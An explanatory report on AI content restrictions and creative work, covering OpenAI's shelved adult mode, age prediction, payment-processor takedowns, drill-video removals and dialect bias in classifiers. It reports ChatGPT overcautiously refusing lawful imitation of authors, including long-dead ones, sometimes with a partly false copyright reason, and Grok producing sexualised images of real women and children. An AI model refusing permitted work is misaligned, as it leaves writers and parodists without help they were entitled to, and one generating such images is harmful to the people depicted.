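OpenAI did not release the feature in December, and an executive moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company delayed it again without setting a new date, though it still intended to release it. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making the models more intelligent and improving their personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*.

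Later that month OpenAI shelved the adult mode indefinitely. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's public explanation had been a lack of time.

OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI had unanimously opposed the plan in January. One member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that employees worried about compulsive use and about chats that became steadily more extreme or replaced real relationships.

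OpenAI's engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual material, and when they added such material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds that some investors saw little reason to risk the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside". A novel can lawfully depict many illegal acts, but few romance writers would want a chatbot to introduce incest unasked. *AI Dungeon*'s model had sometimes introduced unsafe material into players' stories in this way.

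The mode had still not launched in September 2026. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper *Crítica* of Manaus, describes it as postponed but not cancelled, with the existing limits on explicit material still in force. One forum user had cancelled a subscription in October 2025 and planned to return only once OpenAI kept its promise.

### Twelve million minors and the adults on the other side

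An adult mode needs a way to identify adults. In January 2026 OpenAI began using age prediction, in which a model estimates whether a user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the user's stated age, how old the account is, the times of day the user is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies its protections for teenagers, which reduce graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play, among other things.

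The system can make two mistakes. It can take a minor for an adult, or an adult for a minor.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times made the first mistake with about 12% of minors. The Decoder gives the number of users under 18 as about 100 million a week. At that rate,

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million minors

would count as adults. The Next Web puts the error at about 10%, which would make it 10 million. Neither figure is a forecast of how many children would have read erotica. Most might never have asked for it, and Altman had promised it only to verified adults, so OpenAI could have required further proof. But if just one in a hundred of those 12 million had asked and got through, that would still be 120,000 children.

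OpenAI could reduce this number by treating more uncertain users as teenagers, but more adults would then lose access. Suppose a service has 100 million users under 18 and 700 million adults:

| Setting | Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 12%, or 12 million | 3%, or 21 million |
| Stricter | 6%, or 6 million | 5%, or 35 million |

The stricter setting protects 6 million more minors and restricts 14 million more adults. Only the 12% comes from reporting, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rate for misjudged adults. Even under the looser setting, about 98% of the accounts the service classed as adult would belong to adults, so a company could truthfully advertise that figure while millions of children got through.

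The stricter setting is easier to defend because an adult wrongly placed in it can correct the mistake, while a child wrongly given adult access has little reason to. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains how adults can verify their age. Persona, an outside company, checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives the person's date of birth or an age estimate, but not the ID. After the check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age.

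That takes a few minutes, but when the system began misjudging adults in early 2026, some users complained that correcting it invaded their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Writers of erotica have particular reason to hesitate because many publish under pen names. Hart would not let The New York Times print her real name. OpenAI's arrangement reduces the risk of exposure, but an author still has to trust two companies with her identity or her drafts.

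An age prediction can also change, so an author who has used ChatGPT as an adult for months can have her account moved into the teenage version, ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI considers the general topics people discuss, so a novelist who spends her evenings working on a high school romance could plausibly look younger than she is. The company doesn't disclose how much weight it gives to topics.

Restrictions can hurt teenage writers too. A 17-year-old who writes romantic fan fiction or horror may lose help with stories that a school library would stock. Adults who give up freedom for children's sake can fairly expect the children's version to be safe, but its protections don't always work, even when OpenAI has guessed a user's age correctly. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that some guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens didn't work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's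 "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

### When the payment company sets the rule

OpenAI made its own decision about erotica, whereas two computer game shops removed or hid adult work in July 2025 because their payment processors objected to it.

The dispute began with *No Mercy*, a game about incest and rape. It appeared that spring on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, and briefly on itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent artists. Both stopped selling it. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, then published an open letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and other payment companies. The group said it had found hundreds more games on the two sites that featured rape, incest or child sexual abuse, and asked the companies to stop processing payments for them.

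Valve, which owns Steam, responded in mid-July with a new rule against material that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It removed many adult games, including a large number about incest. About a week later, itch.io hid all its adult work, thousands of items, from search and browsing. The site also carries books and comics, so the decision affected writers and illustrators as well as game developers. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, said the site had to act quickly to keep taking payments, which all its artists depended on.

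People who already had a link could still open most of the hidden pages, but new customers couldn't find them. Itch.io hid all these works because it had no time to check them individually, not because it had judged that they broke its rules. At the end of July it began listing free adult work again, since no payment company was involved, and kept looking for a way to sell the rest.

Artists who wanted to object had trouble finding out who was responsible. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly, and that the payment processors between them had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. One example in the rule is material that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". The wording resembles the American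 test for obscenity, but the card network makes the decision, and the artist cannot appeal it to a court.

The pressure affected far more games than those in Collective Shout's complaint, though the group had a real grievance over *No Mercy* and a payment company is entitled to worry about illegal material. A developer with a lawful romance game could follow itch.io's rules and still lose her customers, and itch.io could not bring them back without finding another way to take payments.

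### The women and children in Grok's pictures

In late December 2025, people on X discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or remove most of her clothes. Grok posted the altered pictures as public replies, so the woman could see the picture at the same time as her friends, her employer and the stranger who requested it. Users also had Grok alter photographs of children in this way.

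The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's pictures that it had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or revealing swimwear as well as nudes, and not every adult in them was necessarily a real person, so the total isn't a count of victims. It still shows how much harm a tool can do in less than two weeks when its users need no editing skills.

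X limited Grok's public image tool to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims because it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Less than a week later, X announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, as did California's attorney general. Britain also brought into force a law against creating intimate images of adults without their consent.

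In the United States, the Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This gives victims a remedy, but people can easily copy a picture in that time.

For this kind of material, wrongly allowing an image clearly does more harm than wrongly refusing one. A fashion photographer might lose an afternoon to a mistaken refusal, but an image that should have been blocked can humiliate a schoolgirl for years, even if it is labeled as AI-made. Companies should accept many mistaken refusals here, even though some will affect artists who have their models' permission.

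When OpenAI shelved adult mode, it mentioned the effect of explicit chats but not Grok. However, investors were worrying about OpenAI's reputation only two months after the Grok image scandal, and Inquirer mentions the images when describing the climate in which OpenAI made the decision. The scandal may have made it harder for OpenAI to launch written erotica, even though novelists had no part in it.

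### Whether prose needs the same rule as pictures

OpenAI planned to launch adult mode with erotic text only and to keep barring erotic images, voice and video. A spokesperson described this as "smut rather than pornography", according to AI Apps for Authors.

American law also distinguishes sexual images of real children from written descriptions and images of invented children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed bans on sexual images of children because of the harm done to the children in them. It noted that written descriptions remained constitutionally protected unless they were obscene. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children. It left in place a separate ban on altered photographs of identifiable children, which nobody had challenged. These rulings limit what the government may punish,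 and a company can sensibly refuse sexual material about children in any form.

Prose can hurt real people too. A teenager could ask for an explicit story about a named classmate and send it to the whole class. The classmate would suffer even though nobody would mistake the story for a photograph. The more useful distinction is therefore between real and invented people. It is easier to apply to text, because a model can often tell from a name or description that a request is about a real person, but it can't tell whether a realistic face belongs to somebody.

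The concern about emotional attachment divides written requests in another way:

| Request | Real person depicted | Risk of attachment to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a sex scene that a novelist has written | No | Low |
| Write a sex scene from her outline | No | Low |
| Play a user's lover every night for months | No | High |
| Write an explicit story about a named classmate | Yes | Low |
| Undress a woman in a photograph | Yes | Low |

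OpenAI's stated reason for shelving adult mode applies mainly to the third row. OpenAI's rules already let a model rework sensitive material that the user supplies, which should help with the first row. The romance novelist in the second row has lost a feature because of risks to the user in the third row.

OpenAI could reply that it can't reliably tell writing fiction from seeking companionship, and posts on its own forum support this. One user in *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* was 80 chapters into an interactive story when the model changed. The characters had felt alive to the user, and losing them hurt. Another called ChatGPT "a trusted partner in healing". Both described themselves as storytellers, and they were, but the advisers worried about this kind of bond. A tool that only edits manuscripts or expands outlines would separate the two uses better than a chatbot that also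 offers companionship.

Romance authors already use Sudowrite and NovelCrafter, which vary in how much explicit material they accept, according to AI Apps for Authors. An adult novelist whom ChatGPT refuses can usually write the scene herself or switch to another tool, though switching may take more money or time or produce worse writing. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no comparable alternative, because strangers had chosen to use it on their pictures.

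## Refusals to imitate named authors and artists, 2022 to 2026

Some artists benefit when an AI tool refuses to imitate a named novelist or painter, and many had asked for that protection. Others lose a tool they used for parody, practice or homage. By contrast, romance novelists gain nothing when ChatGPT refuses to write a love scene.

### Living artists' names in image generators

In 2022, users of image generators such as Stable Diffusion found that adding an illustrator's name to a prompt produced pictures resembling that illustrator's work. One of the most popular names to add was that of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and battles. He had never agreed to this, and he worried that the imitations would crowd his own pictures out of search results.

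In October 2023 OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for DALL-E 3 that imitating artists' styles had raised "important questions and concerns within the creative community". It made the tool refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist and added a blocklist of living artists' names. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's new DALL-E 3 AI image generator isn't allowed to copy* reports that artists could also opt out of having their work used to train future models.

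ChatGPT's hidden instructions for DALL-E 3 went further than the public rule. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT could replace the name of any artist who had lived in the last 100 years with adjectives describing the artist's style. It could use earlier artists' names freely. To show what a name adds, OpenAI's documentation compares a picture of a "Picasso-inspired cat", which has abstract features and bright colours, with one made from the same prompt without Picasso's name.

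Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* found that users could still evoke certain styles with detailed descriptions. Reid Southen, a concept artist who worked on *The Hunger Games*, called the block "a charade" and said he wouldn't go through the opt-out process.

OpenAI kept its refusal to imitate living artists when it replaced DALL-E 3 in March 2025, calling this a "conservative approach" while it learned how artists used the new generator. That week, OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company was moving away from blanket refusals and towards preventing real-world harm. The block on living artists was an exception because it applied whatever the user wanted the picture for.

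Within days, users were turning family photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, though some got a copyright warning instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reported both pictures and warnings in its own tests and suggested that the warnings might be unintended. OpenAI then explained that it blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles".

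That distinction is hard to defend in Ghibli's case. Much of the studio's look comes from its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive at the time, so a user could get something close to his style by naming the studio. Hundreds of animators also contribute to a studio's style and make their living from it, even if, as OpenAI could argue, no single animator owns it.

OpenAI did not mention artists' styles in its April 2026 documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.0, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies to its newer generators.

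### What ChatGPT stopped writing in July 2026

ChatGPT began refusing to imitate writers much later. On July 15, 2026, the research outlet No Latency published a comparison of five chatbots. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones, including some who had died recently. Perplexity also refused to imitate living authors. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot wrote the imitations with caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini wrote them without caveats. The comparison covered only 35 responses, about seven per chatbot if No Latency divided them evenly, which is too few to show how consistently each one behaved.

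By July 27, Ars Technica had found that ChatGPT also declined to imitate dead authors. When Ars asked for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King, ChatGPT declined to copy his "exact style" and offered an original piece about small-town dread.

Other outlets then ran their own tests. In *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, Engadget reports asking for an Agatha Christie mystery about a woman whose husband disappears. ChatGPT replied that Christie's works were still under copyright, then wrote a story with qualities she is known for. Engadget thought this looked more like a disclaimer than a firm refusal. *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a Fast Company test in which ChatGPT declined to imitate John Steinbeck but, unprompted, wrote a 750-word story set in the Depression.

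Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, asked for the opening of the *Odyssey* as Stephen King would write it and got a version with his "hallmarks" instead. ChatGPT would still write it in the style of Shakespeare or Marlowe. It also refused to imitate authors who write in languages other than English. Spider's Web's *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza* (2026) reports refusals for Andrzej Sapkowski, who wrote the *Witcher* books, and the poet Czesław Miłosz. SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers* reports the same for the Malaysian novelist Ahadiat Akashah.

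| Author | Died | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| King, Rowling, Sapkowski | Living | Refused |
| Czesław Miłosz | 2004 | Refused |
| Agatha Christie | 1976 | Refused |
| John Steinbeck | 1968 | Refused |
| Ernest Hemingway | 1961 | Imitated in No Latency's tests, refused in Ars Technica's |
| Charles Dickens | 1870 | Imitated in No Latency's tests, refused in Ars Technica's |
| William Shakespeare | 1616 | Imitated |
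| Christopher Marlowe | 1593 | Imitated |

The reports disagree about what rule ChatGPT was following. The Next Web and SAYS concluded that it refused to imitate authors whose work was still in copyright, but Dickens's copyrights expired long ago. *Ya no se puede jugar a imitar a autores con ChatGPT* (2026), in the Spanish magazine *Jot Down*, describes a ban on imitating any writer, living or dead, which doesn't fit the results for Shakespeare and Marlowe. Keverenge reported that ChatGPT still imitated Dickens and Hemingway, but took this from No Latency's comparison, which came out 12 days before the Ars tests. No Latency's and Ars's findings could both have been correct when each ran its tests.

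ChatGPT may have been inconsistent, as it was with Studio Ghibli. The reason it gave for refusing to imitate Agatha Christie was only partly true, because the American copyright in her early novels, including *The Murder at the Vicarage* (1930), has expired.

OpenAI did not explain the change. According to The Next Web, it did not respond to Ars Technica's questions, and the December version of its Model Spec contained no rule against imitating an author's style in text. ChatGPT refused to imitate so many authors, in such similar words, that an unpublished rule is a more likely explanation than mistakes in applying the published ones. If such a rule exists, writers can't look up which authors it covers or argue that ChatGPT has misapplied it.

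The latest reports of the refusals date from August. OpenAI does not appear to have reversed or explained them since, but no newer test seems to show whether they still applied in December 2026. ChatGPT's treatment of dead authors apparently changed within two weeks in July, so the refusals could also have changed by December.

### Why the law leaves style unprotected

Copyright protects particular expression, such as an author's sentences, a detailed plot or the drawing of a character, but generally not a style. Stephen King can sue someone who copies a chapter of *It*, but he has no claim against a novelist merely for writing about frightened children in a small town in Maine. An imitation can still infringe if it is "substantially similar" to a particular work.

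Artists have good reason to want styles to stay open for anyone to use. Most of them learn by imitation, and if the first writer of hard-boiled detective stories had owned the style, later writers would have needed permission to work in it. A property right in style would probably help wealthy estates and studios more than young illustrators, who would have to defend themselves against claims that their work resembled someone else's.

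An imitation can be lawful and still take a living artist's customers. Imitating a novelist used to take talent and months of work, so few people did it well, and those who could often preferred to write their own books. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Law that nobody could previously imitate individual creators' styles "as well and as inexpensively" as AI now can.

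Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how good those imitations are. Writers trained in graduate writing programmes (MFAs) competed with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When judging style, they also saw an excerpt from the original author.

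The result depended on how the researchers used the AI. They first gave the models instructions and samples of each author's writing. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations, while ordinary readers were more divided, The Decoder reported. The researchers then bought digital copies of books by 30 of the authors and trained (fine-tuned) a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's work. After that, even the experts often preferred the AI's writing for both style and quality. The University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) puts the cost at about $81 per author, compared with roughly $25,000 for a professional writer.

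A preference for a 450-word passage doesn't show that anyone would buy a whole novel written that way. A novel needs a plot that holds together for 300 pages, and some readers care who wrote it. The researchers also found that some voices were harder to imitate than others. Even so, the result makes it harder to dismiss authors' fears of losing sales to imitations.

Such losses can matter in court even though copyright does not protect style. When American judges decide whether copying is fair use, they consider its effect on the market for the original work. The Register's *AI does a better job of ripping off the style* reports that the researchers argue courts should therefore reconsider whether training AI on authors' books is fair use.

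In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about the argument that AI could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, one judge accepted the argument but ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the other compared it to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Both cases concerned the copying of books for training, and winning on that point would not have given the authors ownership of their styles.

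### Who gains and who pays

Living authors with a recognisable voice have the most to gain from the refusals. Stephen King would hardly notice the lost sales if a few fans made their own horror stories, but an illustrator who lives on commissions in one distinctive style could lose a month's rent if two clients generated their pictures instead. Some artists also object to being imitated without their permission, even when they lose no money.

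However, refusals might hurt an author who wants AI help with her own books. If she gives her name and asks ChatGPT to draft a scene in her own style, it has no easy way to confirm who she is. She could paste in a chapter and ask it to match the writing, but the published tests didn't cover this.

Refusals to imitate authors who are suing OpenAI help those authors less than they might seem to. According to The Next Web, one complaint cites the model's "uncanny ability to generate text similar to" copyrighted work, but refusing now does not undo the earlier use of their books for training. Hajdari links the change to a $1.5 billion "ruling" against Anthropic, but that was a settlement over pirated copies of books, and refusing to imitate their authors would not have prevented the claim.

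OpenAI gains from the refusals and loses little. Each refusal makes it harder for a plaintiff's lawyer to show a court a convincing imitation, and many users will stay because ChatGPT usually writes something else instead. The refusals may still be justified, since a company can protect itself and authors at once. But OpenAI's self-interest may explain why ChatGPT also refuses to imitate authors who died decades ago.

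Parodists probably lose the most. A parody of Hemingway has to sound like Hemingway, and a story with only "broad qualities" such as fishing and stoicism isn't funny. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the US Supreme Court accepted that a parody must borrow enough for the audience to recognise its target. It also held that ridicule doesn't count as harm under copyright law, even if it destroys demand for the original. British copyright law has had an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche since 2014. ChatGPT's refusals therefore block some writing that courts would allow even if it borrowed protected expression.

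Writers of pastiche, who imitate an author out of affection, face a similar problem. A living author might reasonably object to a pastiche on sale beside her own novels. Estates can have an interest too. Agatha Christie's family authorised Sophie Hannah's new Hercule Poirot novels, and unauthorised imitations could compete with them. It is hard to name anyone whom a refusal to imitate Dickens protects.

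Writers of fan fiction usually need an author's characters more than her voice, so a refusal to imitate it may not hinder them much. When they do want the voice, the case for blocking them is weak, because most give their stories away. The Next Web quoted a Reddit user who complained of losing "soooo specific" prompts that had produced exactly what they wanted.

When AI refuses to imitate named authors, students can't use it to write one scene as Hemingway and then as Dickens, which is a quick way to notice how each builds a sentence. They can still read the real books, and may learn more by attempting the imitation themselves. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, advises against using AI to imitate another writer's distinctive style or voice, as The Next Web reported. Many artists go further and avoid AI altogether.

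A refusal protects authors less, and hinders users less, when users can switch to another tool. If Gemini still behaves as it did in July, anyone ChatGPT refuses can get an imitation there. Someone who plans to sell 50 fake thrillers has a strong reason to switch, while a student with one homework question may give up. OpenAI's refusal could therefore stop more harmless imitations than harmful ones unless other companies adopt it too.

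### What "broad qualities" protect

When a model offers broad qualities instead of a named author's style, the user can keep working without naming the author. Whether this protects the author's income depends on what the buyer wanted.

Suppose an illustrator earns $500 per commission, and ten clients a year would replace her with an AI imitation if they could request one by name. She would lose $5,000 a year. If the AI refuses requests that name her but accepts descriptions of her style, and seven of the ten clients are satisfied with the result, she still loses $3,500. If only two are satisfied, she loses $1,000. Nobody appears to have measured this share for any artist, so claims that blocking names while allowing descriptions protects artists' incomes, or does nothing for them, are guesses.

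Hajdari reports that ChatGPT's substitutes often read flatter than the authors' own work, with short paragraphs and little punch. That doesn't show that the refusal helped, because expert readers also disliked imitations by models given instructions and samples. A better test would give readers three passages for each author: one from the author's book, one a model wrote when given the author's name, and one it wrote when given a description of the style's broad qualities. If readers found the second and third equally close to the first, the refusal would have removed the author's name without reducing the resemblance.

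Removing the name still has some value. Rutkowski's worry about search results concerned his name as much as his brushwork, and a picture that never carried his name is less likely to appear when a client searches for him. In March 2026 Grammarly withdrew a feature that gave feedback "inspired by" well-known writers, after a backlash and a lawsuit led by the journalist Julia Angwin. BusinessGhana's *Grammarly pulls AI author impersonation tool* reports that the chief executive of Grammarly's parent company apologised for having "misrepresented" the experts' voices. The experts mainly complained that the company had used their names and reputations without consent, so generic advice with no names attached would have addressed much of their complaint.

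For an author who fears losing readers to books that resemble hers, the greater danger is probably a model fine-tuned on her novels, whose user doesn't need to type her name. The July reports covered only requests to the ordinary chatbot.

Licensing could protect an author's income more directly. She doesn't own her style under copyright, so she can't license it, but she can license her books for training and charge more if the buyer intends to imitate her. That would help only if companies needed her permission to train on the books, which authors and AI companies were still disputing in court.

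## Musicians, from drill takedowns in 2018 to removals of suspected AI songs in 2026

Musicians have had their own songs taken down, whereas a novelist's books stay on sale when ChatGPT refuses to imitate the novelist. From 2018, platforms removed London rap videos after police warned that the videos could lead to violence. In autumn 2026, a large music distributor withdrew songs over copyright claims that some musicians called false. Detectors for AI-made music were also marking human recordings as artificial at the time.

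### Drill videos and London's police

Drill is a style of rap that began in Chicago and spread to London, where it is especially popular with young Black people. Its performers usually rap in the first person about street violence, often referring to real places, rivals and attacks. NPR's *YouTube removes rap videos blamed for violence* (2018) reports that YouTube had taken down more than 30 drill videos, by the BBC's count, after working with London's Metropolitan Police.

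The police commissioner, Cressida Dick, said the lyrics described stabbings "in great detail, with great joy". She objected most to videos in which gangs taunted each other and announced what they would do. YouTube said it often needed officers' specialist knowledge to recognise real threats. Some rappers tried to protect themselves with disclaimers, such as K-Trap, who opened one video with a notice that its characters were fictional and its events symbolic.

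By early 2019, the police had asked YouTube to remove 129 videos and YouTube had deleted 102, according to Spin. A police unit called Project Alpha has monitored such videos since that year, and it received about £3.3 million from the Home Office in 2024/25.

### The ruling on "Secrets Not Safe"

In January 2022 an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe", the first single by the London rapper Chinx (OS). The police emailed Meta and asked it to review every post containing the track, without alleging that the song broke the law. According to the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022), they supplied background on gang murders and warned that the track could provoke retaliation.

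Meta's rules bar veiled threats. To identify one, its specialists need a first signal, such as a reference to past violence, and a second, such as confirmation from local experts that the reference could be threatening. The lyrics referred to a shooting in 2017, the police provided the confirmation, and Meta removed the clip.

The Board overturned that decision in November 2022. It agreed that the lyrics referred to the shooting, but found too little evidence that a reference to a five-year-old attack still put anyone in danger. No target of the supposed threat had reported feeling endangered. The full track had stayed on streaming services, and the Board knew of no violence that followed. Boasting is a convention of drill, and the Board thought Meta should have given that more weight.

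Meta had also misread the slang. It took "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts translated them as "gun" and "shot". The mistake casts doubt on how carefully Meta had checked the police's account, though it doesn't explain the removal, since the correct reading makes the verse more violent.

On the Board's reading of the rules, this refusal was a mistake, and people made it. Meta's staff removed 52 other posts containing the track, and a program that recognises copies removed another 112. One of the 52 was on Chinx's own account. The penalty for that post pushed him over Meta's limit for violations, so Meta disabled the account and, six months later, permanently deleted it.

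Users normally can't appeal when Meta's specialists make the decision. The person who posted the clip could appeal only because of an error at Meta, and an ordinary reviewer restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta took it down again.

### How many videos the police reported

The Oversight Board used a freedom of information request to ask the police how often they made requests to social media and streaming companies about music. The corrected answer, in the Board's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2023), was 992 requests in a year, leading to 879 removals. The police said that every request concerned only drill. They held no written policy or criteria for making the requests.

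In a 2024 reply, *Freedom of information request reference no* 01.FOI.24.036452, the Metropolitan Police said it did not record whether a song was drill, because the label is subjective. It added that all the music it reported would probably count as drill, rap, hip-hop or something similar. The focus on rap is therefore clear, but the force could hardly know that every song was drill.

The totals conflict too. VICE's *YouTube is Working With Met Police* and Pritchard's 2023 DJ Mag article, *Police are taking down more UK drill and rap videos than ever*, both cite police figures far higher than those in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 reply, *Freedom of information request reference no* 01.FOI.25.043550.

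| Figures from | Period and services | Requests | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, corrected | June 2021 to May 2022, all services | 992 | 89% |
| VICE | 2021, YouTube | 510 | 97% |
| Pritchard | 2022, YouTube | 1,825 | 90% |
| Metropolitan Police | April 2021 to March 2022, YouTube | 148 | 90% |
| Metropolitan Police | April 2022 to March 2023, YouTube | 367 | 86% |

Different dates don't explain the gap, because the last two rows cover all of 2022 and total only 515 requests, far fewer than 1,825. The police may have counted songs in one reply and individual uploads in another, but they haven't said so. The police correctly stress that they only report possible breaches and that the platforms decide, but in all the sources, platforms granted nearly nine in ten requests or more.

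The 2025 reply also suggests that the police have been reporting fewer videos to YouTube. They reported 292 in the year to March 2024 and 68 in the following nine months. YouTube removed all 68.

### What the removals cost rappers

In the summer of 2020, "On Deck" by the Tottenham rapper Abra Cadabra was about to enter the British Top 30, helped by unusually high YouTube views, when YouTube removed the video. Laura Moat, who ran the digital campaign at his distributor, told Pritchard that she traced the removal to a police request. The team appealed and lost, and YouTube required a 30-day wait between appeals. Abra Cadabra did not reach the Top 30 for another two years. Nobody can know how high "On Deck" would have climbed, but a hit single gets much of its audience in a few weeks, so even a successful appeal could have come too late.

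Chinx's win at the Oversight Board had the same problem. YouTube had removed his video after about three days, and by the time of the ruling, ten months later, interest had faded. He also faces restrictions that no platform imposed. After serving four years of an eight-year sentence for a firearms offence, he has to tell police and probation officers about each new release within 24 hours and give them the lyrics.

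A removal can also attract attention to a song. One person in the industry suggested to Pritchard that a removal sends fans to streaming services that pay slightly better. This might help a rapper whose fans already know what to search for, but a newcomer needs strangers to come across the video. Some artists change their work in advance to avoid a removal. EFF reports that popular YouTube channels have advised artists to censor anything that might lead to one.

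The burden falls mostly on young Black men, because of both how drill works and whom the police watch. Readers attribute "I stabbed him" in a crime novel to a character, but a drill rapper says it in his own voice, about streets where he grew up. An officer may hear a confession or a threat, and may sometimes be right. Drill is built on violent boasts, so it constantly raises this doubt. Meta told the Board that its policy on violence had no explicit exception for art and that it preferred to remove such work when in doubt.

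Police records give some indication of who comes under scrutiny. Since February 2023, Project Alpha had recorded the ethnicity of 6,070 people, 58% of whom were Black, and the age of 9,987 people, 55% of whom were under 25. Not all of them were musicians, so the figures don't show whose videos YouTube removed.

### The evidence that removals prevent violence

Young Black Londoners also suffer disproportionately from the violence the police are trying to stop. Michael Railton, a former Project Alpha officer, told Pritchard that some songs used references to real people and attacks to "trigger trauma and trigger shame", and that the removals were meant to "turn down the temperature". The police also say that taking down a song about a murder can spare the victim's family distress. That is a good reason to remove a song that mocks a dead teenager by name, even if nobody would have retaliated.

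As for preventing attacks, the police admitted in the 2024 reply that they could not assess the effect of online material in isolation. Railton admitted that the unit had no clear way to measure its results, but thought not trying would have been worse.

Kleinberg and McFarlane (2020), in *Violent music vs violence and music*, looked for a link between violent crime and the lyrics of 549 songs by 105 London drill artists, released between December 2013 and November 2018. They translated 300 common slang words, scored how positive or negative the language was, and compared changes in the scores over time with police counts of homicide, robbery and violence causing injury. If bleak lyrics led to violence, low scores should come before peaks in crime. They found only one such pair, a low in January 2018 and a peak in homicides that March. Over the whole period, the lyrics became slightly less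 negative while recorded violence rose.

This is evidence against blaming drill in general for London's violence, but it is much less useful for judging a particular video. One song could lead to a killing without changing the overall mood of 549 songs, and most of the recorded crimes had no connection with gangs or music. Negative words are also a poor measure of threats, since a song about grief would score as negative and a cheerful taunt would not. The police's strongest argument was about individual songs. The useful evidence there is the kind the Board found missing, such as an earlier lyric that had led to an attack.

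### What classifiers make of rap lyrics

Police officers initiated the drill removals. Classifiers could cause similar problems when rappers post lyrics as text or paste them into a writing tool, because many classifiers score African American English as more toxic than standard English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of this research, describes a 2019 study in which models trained on popular hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. Some of this bias comes from the people who label the training examples. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

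The problem has persisted. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a widely used classifier called toxic-bert and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate." Suppose a line of dialogue scores 0.30 in standard English and 0.54, or 1.8 times as much, in African American English. A website with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the second version, although its rule mentions neither race nor dialect.

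None of these tests used lyrics, and classifiers might do worse on rap, which adds slang, profanity and reclaimed slurs that they already handle badly. Drill's vocabulary could also cause software to miss threats. In Kleinberg and McFarlane's collection, nearly a fifth of the terms were missing from a list of the 10,000 most common English words. "Ting" can mean a girl, a gun or a thing. A classifier that can't distinguish these meanings could flag a love song and pass a real threat.

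Developers can also make a music tool milder before anyone uses it. *Raply* (2024), a research project on generating rap with less profanity, scored each song in its training data using a list of more than 1,600 swear words and slurs, then dropped the highest-scoring songs, roughly a quarter of the total. A teacher might want such a tool, but a drill artist would get verses from a model trained without the songs closest to his own work, and he would not be told they had been removed.

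### What happened at DistroKid in autumn 2026

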